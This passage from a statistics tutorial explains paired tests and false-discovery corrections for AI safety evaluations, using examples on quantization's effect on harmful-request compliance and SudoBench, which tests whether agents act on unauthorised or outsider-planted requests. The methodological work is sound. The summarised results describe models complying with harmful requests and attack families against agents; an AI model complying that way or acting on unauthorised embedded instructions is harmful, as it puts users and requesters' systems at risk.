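The *net change* is (b − c)/n, and the *total change* is (b + c)/n. A report should give both, along with the total change between identical runs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) follows much of this advice when it compares two ways of compressing a model. It reports the net difference in accuracy, the changes in each direction and their sum, averaged over five pairs of runs.

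Repeats also provide a check on the net change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), 40 model set-ups answered the same questions about self-interest twice. The two rates typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, about as often as expected by chance. Rates for an unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so a difference of that size is weak evidence of a real change if the two conditions ran on different instances.

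### A noise floor for quantization

The software that runs a model can change its answers even without random sampling. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured these changes before attributing any to quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. The paper tested two Cloudflare models that choose one option from a fixed list, for example whether an agent should call a tool. The models always take the most probable option, so identical arithmetic would give identical decisions.

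Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the server with the same settings, switched the serving program (the engine), changed how many requests the model processed together (the batch), and swapped a low-level routine that does part of the arithmetic (the kernel). The table shows how many of the same 2,400 decisions changed each time. Where it gives a range, the range covers different engines or formats, or repeated restarts.

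| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, unquantized | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| Restart, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, 4-bit | 20 | 4 to 22 |
| Engine | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit quantization | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| 4-bit quantization | 139 | 84 to 136 |

Quantization to 4 bits clearly changed more decisions than anything else. The evidence for an effect at 8 bits is less clear, since the smallest effect, 21 changed decisions, is about the same as the 20 that changed when a 4-bit model was restarted. That comparison is strict, though, because the 21 changes occurred in an engine where restarting the unquantized model changed no decisions.

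The noise also depended on the particular build. Three instances of the 27B model in one 4-bit format disagreed pairwise on 4, 22 and 22 decisions. Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore advise evaluators to repeat the quantized build more than once and report the largest disagreement. Their figures come from one device and two related models, so evaluators using other systems need to measure the noise themselves.

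On the full set of 31,275 questions, a 4-bit version of the 27B model changed 1,000 answers. It got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 430 right that the original had got wrong. The other 134 changes were from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy barely changed, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.84. But switching engines changed only about 155 answers, so noise from the serving software explains little of the 1,000 changes.

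Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, applies the same idea to harmful requests. Kaya's chat models always chose the most probable next word, and repeats of two of them reproduced 100 replies exactly, so a plain repeat would have put the noise at zero. Kaya instead used an 8-bit copy as the comparison, because it predicted text almost exactly as well as the original. The judge's label still changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, depending on the model, but no failure rate changed significantly.

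For one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests. With the 8-bit copy, 9.6% of labels changed and the failure rate rose by 0.7 percentage points. With the 4-bit copy, 18.0% of labels changed (68 new failures and 33 resolved) and the failure rate rose by 6.2 points. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that 8-bit quantization can have a real effect, so the 8-bit changes may overstate the noise, which makes them a cautious benchmark for the 4-bit result.

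### Why one sample per prompt is enough for a valid test

McNemar's test remains valid when responses are random. Suppose the evaluator samples each response independently and a condition leaves each prompt's failure probability θᵢ unchanged. Prompt i then changes from pass to failure with probability (1 − θᵢ)θᵢ and from failure to pass with probability θᵢ(1 − θᵢ). These probabilities are equal, so each discordant pair is equally likely to go in either direction, and b has the binomial distribution that the exact test assumes. This holds even if the prompts differ in difficulty or share a template. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the same distribution for experiments that randomly assign a treatment within each pair.

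A weaker null hypothesis lets individual prompts change as long as the average failure rate stays the same. For a fixed set of prompts, b − c then has mean zero and variance

$$\sum_i\left[\theta_i(1-\theta_i)+\varphi_i(1-\varphi_i)\right]$$

The chi-square version of the test uses b + c to estimate this variance. By the formula for the chance of a changed outcome, the expected value of b + c is larger than the variance by the sum of (φᵢ − θᵢ)². The test is therefore conservative in large samples, rejecting less often than its nominal rate. For example, if 50 prompts always get worse and 50 always get better, b − c is zero in every run and the test never rejects.

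When the prompts are independent random draws from a population, sampling them adds exactly the missing variance, so the test is no longer conservative. Shared templates matter for this population-level claim because prompts built from the same template are not independent draws.

### Using several samples per prompt

Extra samples provide more information, but it isn't obvious how to use them in McNemar's test. Suppose an evaluator draws three samples per prompt under each condition, and only six prompts ever fail.

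| Prompt | Baseline failures | Failures when reworded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +3 |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | +2 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0 of 3 each | 1 of 3 each | +1 each |
| 6 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | −1 |

The order of the samples is arbitrary, so Buskila rejects pairing the first baseline sample with the first reworded sample, the second with the second, and so on, for the medical grid. Here, that pairing would give b = 8 and c = 1, with an exact p-value of 0.039, but shuffling the samples can change the p-value. A prompt with one failure under each condition gives no discordant pairs if the two failures have the same position and two if they don't.

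This pairing also ignores clustering by prompt. If a rewording makes one prompt much worse, all three of its pairs tend to change together, but the test treats them as independent evidence. The test remains valid for the hypothesis that no prompt changed at all, but evaluators usually want to know the average effect on similar prompts.

**Majority votes.** Taking the most common of the three outcomes gives one pair per prompt. In the example, only prompts 1 and 2 change, and the p-value is 0.50. The probability that at least two of three samples fail is

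$$3\theta^2(1-\theta)+\theta^3$$

so a prompt with a 10% failure probability fails the majority vote only 2.8% of the time. The vote measures how many prompts fail more often than not, and it hides rare failures.

This can waste a lot of data. Suppose a condition raises the failure probability from 5% to 10% on each of 200 prompts, with three samples per prompt in each condition. A test that uses all the samples detects the change about 90% of the time. The mid-p McNemar test detects it only about 30% of the time with majority votes, compared with about 45% when it uses one sample per prompt and discards the other two.

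In Larsen's refusal experiments on four models, at least one of 20 responses was compliant for 454 combinations of model and harmful prompt. In 31% of these combinations, the model complied in fewer than one response in five. A majority label would not record compliance for any of that 31%, although a persistent user could obtain it by asking again.

Majority voting may also have affected Buskila's conclusions about the two wordings that insist on an answer. These wordings raised the failure rate by 3.6 and 3.1 points, and McNemar's test on majority votes gives adjusted p-values of 0.19 and 0.098. Buskila calls them "essentially inert". But a regression on all the responses, with standard errors clustered by question, gives p-values of 0.011 and 0.034. The same adjustment for five wordings would make these 0.014 and 0.034. On diagnosis questions, the two wordings raised the failure rate from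 33% to 52% and 48%, so they have an effect on at least one topic.

A sign-flip permutation test uses the number of failures on each prompt. The evaluator calculates the difference in failure rate for each prompt and adds up the differences. If the condition has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The p-value is therefore the share of all possible sign assignments that give a total at least as far from zero as the observed one.

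In the example, the differences in failure counts add up to +7. Six prompts have 2⁶ = 64 sign arrangements, and 10 of them give a total of at least 7 in either direction, so p = 10/64, or 0.16. With one sample per prompt, this procedure is the same as the exact McNemar test.

The choice of how to analyze repeated runs can change the p-value considerably. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) compared memory systems for coding agents on 22 tasks, with three runs of each. In one comparison, one system alone succeeded in 24 paired runs and the other alone in 3. After a correction for five comparisons, McNemar's test on the pooled runs gives p = 0.0002. The sign-flip test, which reverses all three runs of a task together, gives 0.037, and using each task's majority vote gives 0.195.

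The sign-flip test can also flip the signs of all related prompts in a group together. In another of Zhang and Lin's comparisons, a more detailed record of the earlier task turned 14 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. The adjusted McNemar p-value was 0.025, but the result was no longer significant when they flipped the signs of related tasks together.

**Cluster-adjusted McNemar tests.** For larger evaluations, a formula can replace the list of sign arrangements. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compares patients' answers with their relatives', gives a version by Durkalski and colleagues:

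$$\chi^2=\frac{\left(\sum_k d_k\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^2},\qquad d_k=\frac{b_k-c_k}{n_k}$$

Here k indexes the prompts, and nₖ is the number of sample pairs for prompt k. The order of the samples no longer matters, because bₖ − cₖ is the difference in the number of failures. The denominator is the variance of the total under random sign flips, so the formula is the normal approximation to the sign-flip test. For the six prompts it gives 49/17 = 2.88 and p = 0.09, compared with p = 0.16 from the sign-flip test itself, so six changed prompts are too few for the approximation.

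**Mixed logistic models.** These models give each prompt its own starting level and estimate how far the condition shifts it:

$$\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}=\alpha_i+\beta x$$

Here x is 0 under the baseline and 1 under the other condition, and αᵢ varies between prompts. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models on 100 orthodontic questions, uses McNemar tests and also fits a model with a separate level for each question. A single β assumes the condition has the same effect on every prompt. If the effect varies, the evaluator should let β vary too, or the model will overstate the evidence about similar prompts.

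The sign-flip test on per-prompt rates is the best default for comparing two conditions. It uses all the samples and doesn't require a model of how prompts differ.

### Refuse, hedge and comply

Reducing three labels to pass or fail can hide where a change came from. One of Buskila's insistent wordings raised compliance by 3.1 points, while hedging fell by 2.1 points and refusals by 1.0. If hedges also counted as failures, the failure rate would rise by 1.0 point instead of 3.1.

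With three labels, the paired outcomes form a 3 × 3 table. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of prompts with label i under the baseline and label j under the other condition. Bowker's test, published in 1948, checks whether changes between every two labels are equally common in both directions:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i<j}\frac{(n_{ij}-n_{ji})^2}{n_{ij}+n_{ji}}$$

Each term is a McNemar statistic for one pair of labels. With R labels, the full statistic has R(R − 1)/2 degrees of freedom (*A measure of departure from symmetry via the Fisher-Rao distance*, 2024), so it has 3 when there are three labels.

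The *Stuart-Maxwell test* checks whether the overall share of each label stayed the same. Let m_RH be the number of prompts that moved between refuse and hedge in either direction, with m_RC and m_HC defined in the same way for the other pairs, and let d_R, d_H and d_C be the changes in the total number of each label. The statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{m_{HC}\,d_R^2+m_{RC}\,d_H^2+m_{RH}\,d_C^2}{m_{RH}m_{RC}+m_{RH}m_{HC}+m_{RC}m_{HC}}$$

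with 2 degrees of freedom, because the three changes must add up to zero.

The Stuart-Maxwell and Bowker tests can disagree. Suppose 20 prompts move from refuse to hedge, 20 from hedge to comply and 20 from comply to refuse. The total for each label is unchanged, so the Stuart-Maxwell statistic is 0, while Bowker's is 60. The Stuart-Maxwell test is better for testing whether the mix of responses changed. Bowker's test can detect that prompts changed labels even when the mix did not change, but it misses changes that balance within each pair of labels. The chi-squared approximations for both tests are poor when few prompts move between some labels, as often happens with hedges.

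Clustering affects these tests too. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three language models 200 descriptions of patients and let each model diagnose, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. Stuart-Maxwell tests found a difference between every pair of models, with adjusted p-values from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰. But the 200 descriptions came from 50 cases, each shown with four amounts of evidence. If the four versions of a case carried no more information than one, the smallest test statistic would fall from 46.6 to 11.6, and its unadjusted p-value would be about 0.003. That would still be evidence that the models differ, but far weaker evidence than the published p-values.

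## Which of the many differences in a grid are real?

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 comparisons in which no condition has an effect, and calls every p-value of 0.05 or less significant. If each test has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, five comparisons will be significant by chance on average. If the tests are also independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Exact McNemar tests would produce fewer false positives, because their false-positive rate is usually well below 5%, but a large grid will still contain some.

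Five false positives do more harm in a short list of significant results than in a long one. A list of 50 would still be mostly right, but a list of six would be nearly worthless. The false discovery rate measures the share of significant results that are false positives.

### What the false discovery rate promises

Let R be the number of null hypotheses that an evaluator rejects, and V the number of those that are in fact true. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false rejections:

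$$\text{FDR}=\operatorname{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

The maximum in the denominator sets the share to zero when there are no rejections.

An FDR of 5% means that the share of rejections that are false averages 5% over many repetitions of the whole evaluation, but the share in any one grid can be much higher. The chance that it reaches γ is at most the FDR divided by γ, a result left as an exercise in Hemerik's *Multiple Testing* (2026). With an FDR of 5%, at least half of the rejections are therefore false in at most 10% of evaluations. In a grid where no condition has any effect, every rejection is false, so the share is 1 if anything is rejected and 0 otherwise. A 5% FDR then means that 5% of such evaluations report at least one false difference.

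The FDR also describes the list of rejections as a whole, and the weakest results on the list can be much less reliable than that. Suppose 50 of 100 null hypotheses are true, and the evaluator rejects the 40 with p-values up to 0.02. On average, one true null will have a p-value that low, so about one rejection in 40 is false. That p-value is as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.02 as below 0.01, so about half a false rejection is expected in the upper range. If only two of the 40 rejected p-values are in that range, each has about a 25% chance of being false.

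### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure takes m p-values and a chosen FDR limit q, such as 0.05.

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and call the i-th one p₍ᵢ₎.
2. Compare each p₍ᵢ₎ with its own limit, iq/m.
3. Find the largest i for which p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ iq/m.
4. Reject that null hypothesis and every one with a smaller p-value. If no p-value is within its limit, reject nothing.

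Because the procedure searches for the largest i, it can reject a hypothesis whose p-value is above its own limit. Another of Hemerik's exercises has the p-values 0.015, 0.025, 0.030, 0.200 and 0.720. At q = 0.05 the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first two p-values are above their limits, but the third equals its limit, so the procedure rejects all three hypotheses.

The limits follow from a rough estimate of the number of false rejections. If an evaluator rejects every hypothesis with a p-value up to t, the m₀ true nulls produce at most m₀t false rejections on average. m₀ is unknown but cannot exceed m, so mt is a cautious estimate. When the cut-off is p₍ᵢ₎, there are i rejections, and the estimated false share is mp₍ᵢ₎/i. The procedure rejects as many hypotheses as it can while keeping this estimate at or below q.

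The same estimate gives the *adjusted p-value*, the smallest q at which the procedure would reject a given hypothesis. A hypothesis is rejected if its own p-value or any larger one is within its limit, so the formula takes the minimum over all of them:

$$\tilde p_{(i)}=\min\left(1,\;\min_{j\ge i}\frac{m\,p_{(j)}}{j}\right)$$

In the exercise, mp₍ᵢ₎/i is 0.075, 0.0625, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.72. The smallest value at or after each of the first three positions is 0.05, so all three have an adjusted p-value of 0.05.

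### Why the procedure limits the FDR

The estimate mt illustrates the idea but isn't a proof, because the cut-off depends on the same p-values it is applied to. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short argument that handles this dependence.

Suppose a true null hypothesis has p-value P, and let R′ be the number of rejections if P were replaced by zero. If the procedure rejects this hypothesis, P is at or below the final cut-off, so lowering it to zero doesn't change the number of rejections, and R = R′. The procedure therefore rejects the hypothesis exactly when P ≤ qR′/m, and the hypothesis then adds 1/R′ to the share of rejections that are false.

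R′ depends only on the other p-values. If P is independent of them, the chance that P ≤ qR′/m is at most qR′/m, whatever the value of R′. The expected contribution of this true null to the false share is therefore at most

$$\frac{qR'}{m}\times\frac{1}{R'}=\frac{q}{m}$$

Adding up the contributions of all m₀ true nulls gives

$$\text{FDR}\le q\,\frac{m_0}{m}$$

The limits have to grow in proportion to i so that the R′ in the cut-off cancels the R′ in the share. The FDR equals the bound when the p-values of true nulls are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Exact McNemar p-values for true nulls are larger on average, so the FDR is below the bound.

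### The five medical comparisons

Buskila applied the procedure to five McNemar tests, one for each altered wording of the medical questions. Running the formula backwards on the published adjusted p-values recovers most of the unadjusted ones.

| Wording | Position | Adjusted p-value | Unadjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical board exam | 1 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Doctor's advice; question repeated three times | 2 and 3 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for both | about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for one, 0.9 to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the other |
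| "You must answer" | 4 | 0.098 | 0.078 |
| "Ignore all you know" | 5 | 0.189 | 0.189 |

The largest p-value never changes, because its multiplier is 5/5. The adjustment multiplies the fourth-smallest by 5/4, so its unadjusted value must have been 0.098 × 4/5 = 0.078. It multiplies the smallest by 5.

The second and third have the same adjusted value for the same reason as the tie in Hemerik's exercise. The third p-value was about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, and multiplying it by 5/3 gives the adjusted value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The second p-value is multiplied by 5/2, but if the result is more than 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, the formula uses the third's adjusted value instead. The second p-value can therefore be anywhere from about 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ up to the third. We also can't tell which of the two wordings came second. The tie doesn't mean that the wordings have equal p-values, let alone equal effects.

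The correction changes no conclusion here. The two p-values that are not significant after adjustment, 0.078 and 0.189, were already above 0.05 before it. The other three are so small that they remain significant after a correction for only five tests.

### SudoBench: 90 comparisons

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has a larger grid. It tests whether AI agents act only on requests that the requester has the authority to make. The prompts come in pairs that contain the same request but differ in one fact about who is asking or what they are allowed to do, so the agent should carry out the request in one prompt and refuse it in the other. A pair passes only if the agent gets both prompts right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair.

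There are three attack families of 45 pairs each. In *confused deputy* pairs, a user asks for something they may or may not have permission to do. In *source-label* pairs, the request is inside a document written by either a verified colleague or an unverified outsider. In *scope-check* pairs, the document always comes from a verified colleague, but the permissions change.

At baseline, the agent receives no information about authority. The other three conditions add labels showing who wrote each document, a list of permissions, or both. Ten models were tested, with one run per condition. Comparing each of these three conditions with the baseline, for every model and each of the three families, gives 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 exact McNemar tests. Each test has 45 pairs, and each pair counts as one prompt.

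Of the 90 p-values, 63 are below 0.05. Siu and colleagues report them without a correction, arguing that their main claims rest on patterns across many cells. In an appendix, they find that 51 would remain significant at 0.05/90, or about 0.00056. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests is the *Bonferroni correction*, which limits the chance of even one false rejection in the whole grid. It is much stricter than FDR control.

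The published counts of discordant pairs are enough to apply Benjamini-Hochberg instead. At q = 0.05 it rejects 61 null hypotheses, the 51 that Bonferroni rejects and ten more. The table shows some of the cells near the two thresholds, where b is the number of pairs that pass only at baseline and c is the number that pass only with the added information.

| Model, attack family and added information | b | c | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Adjusted p-value | Significant after |
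|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, source-label, both | 3 | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0283 | 0.0009 | both corrections |
| GPT-5.4, source-label, labels | 1 | 14 | 0.0010 | 0.0289 | 0.0017 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Grok 4.20, scope-check, permissions | 1 | 11 | 0.0063 | 0.032 | 0.010 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| GPT-5.4, source-label, both | 2 | 11 | 0.0225 | 0.0339 | 0.033 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Grok 4.20, scope-check, both | 3 | 12 | 0.0352 | 0.0344 | 0.051 | neither |
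| GPT-5.4, source-label, permissions | 1 | 8 | 0.0391 | 0.0350 | 0.056 | neither |
| MiniMax M2.7, scope-check, permissions | 4 | 12 | 0.0768 | 0.0356 | 0.108 | neither |

Giving Grok 4.20 a list of permissions improved 11 scope-check pairs and made one worse. The p-value of 0.0063 is more than ten times the Bonferroni threshold but only a fifth of its Benjamini-Hochberg limit. When Grok also received labels, 12 pairs improved and three got worse. That p-value, 0.0352, ranks 62nd of 90 and is just above its Benjamini-Hochberg limit of 62 × 0.05/90 = 0.0344.

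Bonferroni is especially likely to miss real differences when cells are small. Even if every discordant pair goes the same way, the exact test needs 12 of them to meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00056, which is a change of at least 27 percentage points in a cell of 45 pairs. Six are enough to meet the Benjamini-Hochberg limit of 0.0339 for the 61st-smallest p-value, a change of 13 points.

### What the result depends on

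The limit for each p-value depends on the rest of the grid. Grok's 1-against-11 cell passes easily because dozens of other comparisons have smaller p-values. If an evaluator had tested only Grok, the cell's p-value of 0.0063 would be the smallest of nine. Its limit would be 0.05/9 = 0.0056, its adjusted p-value would be 0.057, and the procedure would reject nothing. The evidence about Grok is the same in both analyses, but when a grid has many real effects, the procedure can include weaker results among its rejections without exceeding the FDR limit.

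The result for the two borderline cells also depends on which of two reasonable versions of McNemar's test we use. With mid-p values, the 3-against-12 and 1-against-8 cells both have a p-value of 0.021, and Benjamini-Hochberg rejects both, for 63 rejections in total.

Another 20 of the 90 cells have five discordant pairs or fewer, too few for the exact test to find a significant difference, but they count towards m and so make every limit stricter. Evaluators can leave such cells out of the correction if they set the rule for doing so before seeing the results. The rule uses only the number of discordant pairs, which carries no information about their direction when the null hypothesis is true. With the remaining 70 tests, the 62nd and 63rd limits rise to 0.0443 and 0.0450, and all 63 results below 0.05 stay significant. A report should still list the 20 excluded cells as untested.

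Labels showing who wrote a document cannot reveal the right answer in the confused deputy and scope-check families. The 20 tests of labels alone in those families are therefore a useful check on chance, since they should mostly find no significant difference. Their smallest p-value is 0.23. All the other results above 0.05 come from two models, Grok 4.20 and MiniMax M2.7.

If the 27 nulls with p-values above 0.05 are the only true ones, Benjamini-Hochberg's bound on the false discovery rate, qm₀/m, is 0.05 × 27/90, or 1.5%, which is stricter than the nominal 5%. Even with no correction, 27 true nulls would produce at most 1.35 false positives on average, about 2% of a list of 63. Correction matters much less when most differences in a grid are real than when few are, but an evaluator can't know in advance which will be the case.

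### Tests that share a baseline

The proof assumed that the p-value of each true null is independent of all the others. Grids usually break this assumption because they compare several conditions with the same baseline run. If the baseline happens to have unusually few failures, every other condition looks worse.

To calculate the strength of this link, suppose two conditions have no effect, so that the number of failures in each of the three runs has the same variance σ² on a fixed set of prompts. Let X₀ be the number at baseline and X₁ and X₂ the numbers under the two conditions. The differences X₁ − X₀ and X₂ − X₀ each have variance 2σ², and their covariance is σ², the variance of the shared baseline. Their correlation is therefore one half. All five medical comparisons share a baseline in this way.

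Shared prompts can also make tests dependent if the evaluator wants to generalize beyond those prompts. Siu and colleagues limit their conclusions to the 135 pairs in the benchmark. With the pairs fixed, only the models' responses vary by chance, so tests of different models are independent despite sharing pairs. Dependence then remains only within 30 groups of three tests, each group with its own baseline. If the conclusions covered similar requests in general, an unusual selection of pairs could affect the results of all ten models at once.

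Dependence between tests can make false rejections occur together without changing the FDR. If five true nulls always have identical p-values, Benjamini-Hochberg at the 5% level rejects all five when the shared p-value is 0.05 or less and none otherwise. The FDR is still 5%, but any false rejection comes with four others. Comparisons against the same baseline are also dependent, so several significant results among them are weaker confirmation of each other than they appear to be.

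### Positive dependence and two-sided tests

Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the bound qm₀/m also holds under *positive regression dependence on a subset* (PRDS), where the subset is the set of true nulls. Roughly, this condition requires that a larger p-value for a true null never makes large p-values in other tests less likely. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024), which discusses brain imaging, describes the condition as requiring that a small p-value for a true null not make small p-values in other tests less likely.

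A shared baseline seems to meet the positive-dependence condition for Benjamini-Hochberg, since it creates positive correlations. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) notes that, for one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, the condition holds if no true null is negatively correlated with any other test. But McNemar's test is normally two-sided, so a small p-value can come from a large increase or a large decrease. These push a correlated statistic in opposite directions, so the argument for one-sided tests no longer works.

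For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controlled the FDR for correlated two-sided normal tests, because simulations kept supporting this belief. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved it with a counterexample found by the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro. In the example, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and one hidden factor influences every test. When this factor is extreme in one direction, true nulls produce more extreme statistics and real effects are easier to detect. The extra correct rejections loosen the cut-off just when more true nulls are close to it. At a nominal level of 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04% when the number of tests is large enough.

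That excess is tiny, but Lei found worse cases. For two-sided tests, the FDR can reach at least 6.3% at a nominal 5%, and at least 1.36% at a nominal 1%. Every correlation in Lei's two-sided construction is positive, so an evaluator can't rely on positive correlations alone to guarantee FDR control. For one-sided tests, the FDR can reach 8.1% at a nominal 5%, but only if some of the correlations are negative.

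These examples were built to make the procedure fail, and more ordinary dependence does little harm. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, calculates a two-sided FDR of 4.97% at a nominal 5% for 199 weakly correlated true nulls and one real effect negatively correlated with them. Shortly before the counterexample appeared, Hemerik observed that the procedure often controls the FDR in practice, especially with two-sided p-values, and tends to be too strict when tests have strong positive dependence. The counterexample is consistent with that observation, though it shows that FDR control isn't guaranteed.

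### The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction

An evaluator who wants a guarantee under any form of dependence can use another result from the 2001 paper. Whatever the links between the tests, the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is at most

$$q\,\frac{m_0}{m}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m\right)$$

The *Benjamini-Yekutieli* procedure divides every limit by the sum in brackets, which restores control at q. The sum grows roughly like the logarithm of m, from 2.28 for five tests to 5.08 for 90.

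All three significant medical comparisons remain significant after this correction. The tied adjusted p-values, multiplied by 2.28, rise from 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.3 × 10⁻⁴. In SudoBench, at least 56 of the 61 rejections remain. Grok's 1-against-11 cell is no longer significant, because its adjusted p-value rises from 0.010 to just over 0.05.

Wei also proves an upper bound that does not grow with the number of tests, for true nulls with normally distributed statistics and any correlations. For two-sided tests it is

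$$u\left(1+\ln\frac1u\right),\qquad u=e\,q\,\frac{m_0}{m}$$

where e is about 2.718 and u must be below 1. If nearly all the nulls are true and q is 0.05, this gives 41%. The Benjamini-Yekutieli bound is 25% for 90 tests and exceeds 41% only in grids of more than about 1,900 tests. Wei's bound is therefore mainly of theoretical interest for safety evaluations. Both bounds are far above the worst FDR that anyone has constructed for two-sided normal tests at this level.

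*Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes the PRDS condition as "quite restrictive" and the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure as much more conservative than the original Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Benjamini-Hochberg is the better default for a typical grid. In a grid of 90 tests, Benjamini-Yekutieli makes every p-value limit about five times stricter to protect against an excess in the false discovery rate, which was 1.3 percentage points in Lei's worst two-sided example. Benjamini-Yekutieli is useful for showing which results hold under any dependence between the tests.

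Evaluators can also remove some of the dependence when they design the evaluation, by giving each condition its own independent baseline run on the same fixed prompts. No two comparisons then share a baseline, and the calculated correlation of one half disappears. For SudoBench, each model and family would need three baseline runs instead of one, which raises its total from four runs to six.

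## When should a grid control false discoveries, and when something stricter or nothing?

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false rejections in order to find more real differences than a stricter correction would. It works well when the results only decide which cells to examine again. A stricter correction is better when a single false rejection would undermine the whole conclusion, and no correction is needed when only one comparison matters.

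### Methods that limit the chance of any false rejection

The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection in the family of tests. With the Bonferroni threshold of α/m, each of the m₀ true nulls has at most an α/m chance of a false rejection. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

$$\text{FWER}\le m_0\,\frac{\alpha}{m}\le\alpha$$

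This holds under any dependence between the tests, but it reduces power. Hemerik notes that the FWER is far below α when many of the nulls are false or when the tests have strong positive dependence. Grids often have both features, because some conditions change the model's behaviour and all conditions share a baseline.

Holm's procedure, published in 1979, recovers some of the lost power. The evaluator compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), then α/(m − 2), and so on, rejecting nulls until a p-value exceeds its limit. Suppose m₀ of the m nulls are true. When the procedure first rejects a true null, all earlier rejections were correct, so there were at most m − m₀ of them and the current limit is at most α/m₀. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true nulls to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less, which happens with probability at most α.

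Holm rejects everything Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, under the same assumptions, but the gain can be small. On the 90 SudoBench comparisons, Bonferroni rejects 51 nulls. The 52nd p-value, 0.0010, is below Holm's limit of 0.05/39 = 0.0013, so Holm rejects that null too. Holm still doesn't reject the null for Grok's 1-against-11 cell, whose p-value of 0.0063 is above the limit of about 0.0015.

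Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's when the family is all pairwise comparisons among several models. If models A and B have different failure rates, C cannot match both. So with three models, one correct rejection leaves at most one true null, and the p-value limits are α/3, α and α instead of Holm's α/3, α/2 and α.

The Romano-Wolf procedure estimates the dependence between tests from the data. A program resamples whole prompts, keeping each prompt's outcomes under all conditions together, and shifts the results so that no condition has an effect. For each resample, it records the largest test statistic in the family. An observed statistic is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. The program then repeats the process with the hypotheses it has not rejected. When tests are strongly correlated, the maxima are smaller, so the cut-off is lower than Bonferroni's.

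### Matching the error rate to the decision

Suppose an evaluator tests 90 cells to decide which ones a colleague should investigate by hand. If one lead in twenty is false, the colleague wastes some time but the other nineteen leads are unaffected, so the false discovery rate (FDR) is the right error rate to control. But if the evaluator picks the most striking cell and publishes the claim that a certain system prompt makes a certain model less safe, the evaluator should control the family-wise error rate (FWER), because a false rejection in that cell makes the claim wrong however many rejections elsewhere in the grid are correct.

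A single comparison that the evaluator chose before seeing any results needs no correction, even if the same report contains a hundred others. This exemption does not apply if the evaluator would have emphasized a different comparison had this one been disappointing.

A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose a developer will announce that a fix works in all five categories of a benchmark only if all five tests are significant. Each test can then use the full 5% level. If the fix does nothing in one category, the developer can make the announcement only if that category's test falsely rejects, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. A developer who instead lists whichever categories turn out significant does need a correction.

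### Missed hazards and false alarms

Statisticians usually treat false positives as worse than missed effects. Hemerik explains that researchers publish rejections and tend to ignore other results, and that a failure to reject is not a claim, so in a sense it is not an error. This reasoning applies poorly to safety screening, because a developer may well release a model when the tests find no new failures, and a missed hazard then reaches users.

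The table gives approximate results for a grid of 100 independent comparisons. Ten conditions truly increase failures, each by enough that a single test at the 5% level would detect the increase 85% of the time.

| Rule | Real increases found, out of 10 | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, FDR 20% | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, FDR 5% | 5.0 | 0.2 |
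| Bonferroni, FWER 5% | 3.2 | under 0.1 |

Bonferroni avoids four or five false alarms but misses almost seven of the ten hazards. For a screen, an FDR of 20% is much more sensible if someone follows up the results. The evaluator can rerun the nine or so flagged cells on new prompts and apply Holm to those tests alone, because the new data played no part in choosing the cells. Holm's strictest threshold is then 0.05/9 = 0.0056, compared with 0.0005 for the whole grid.

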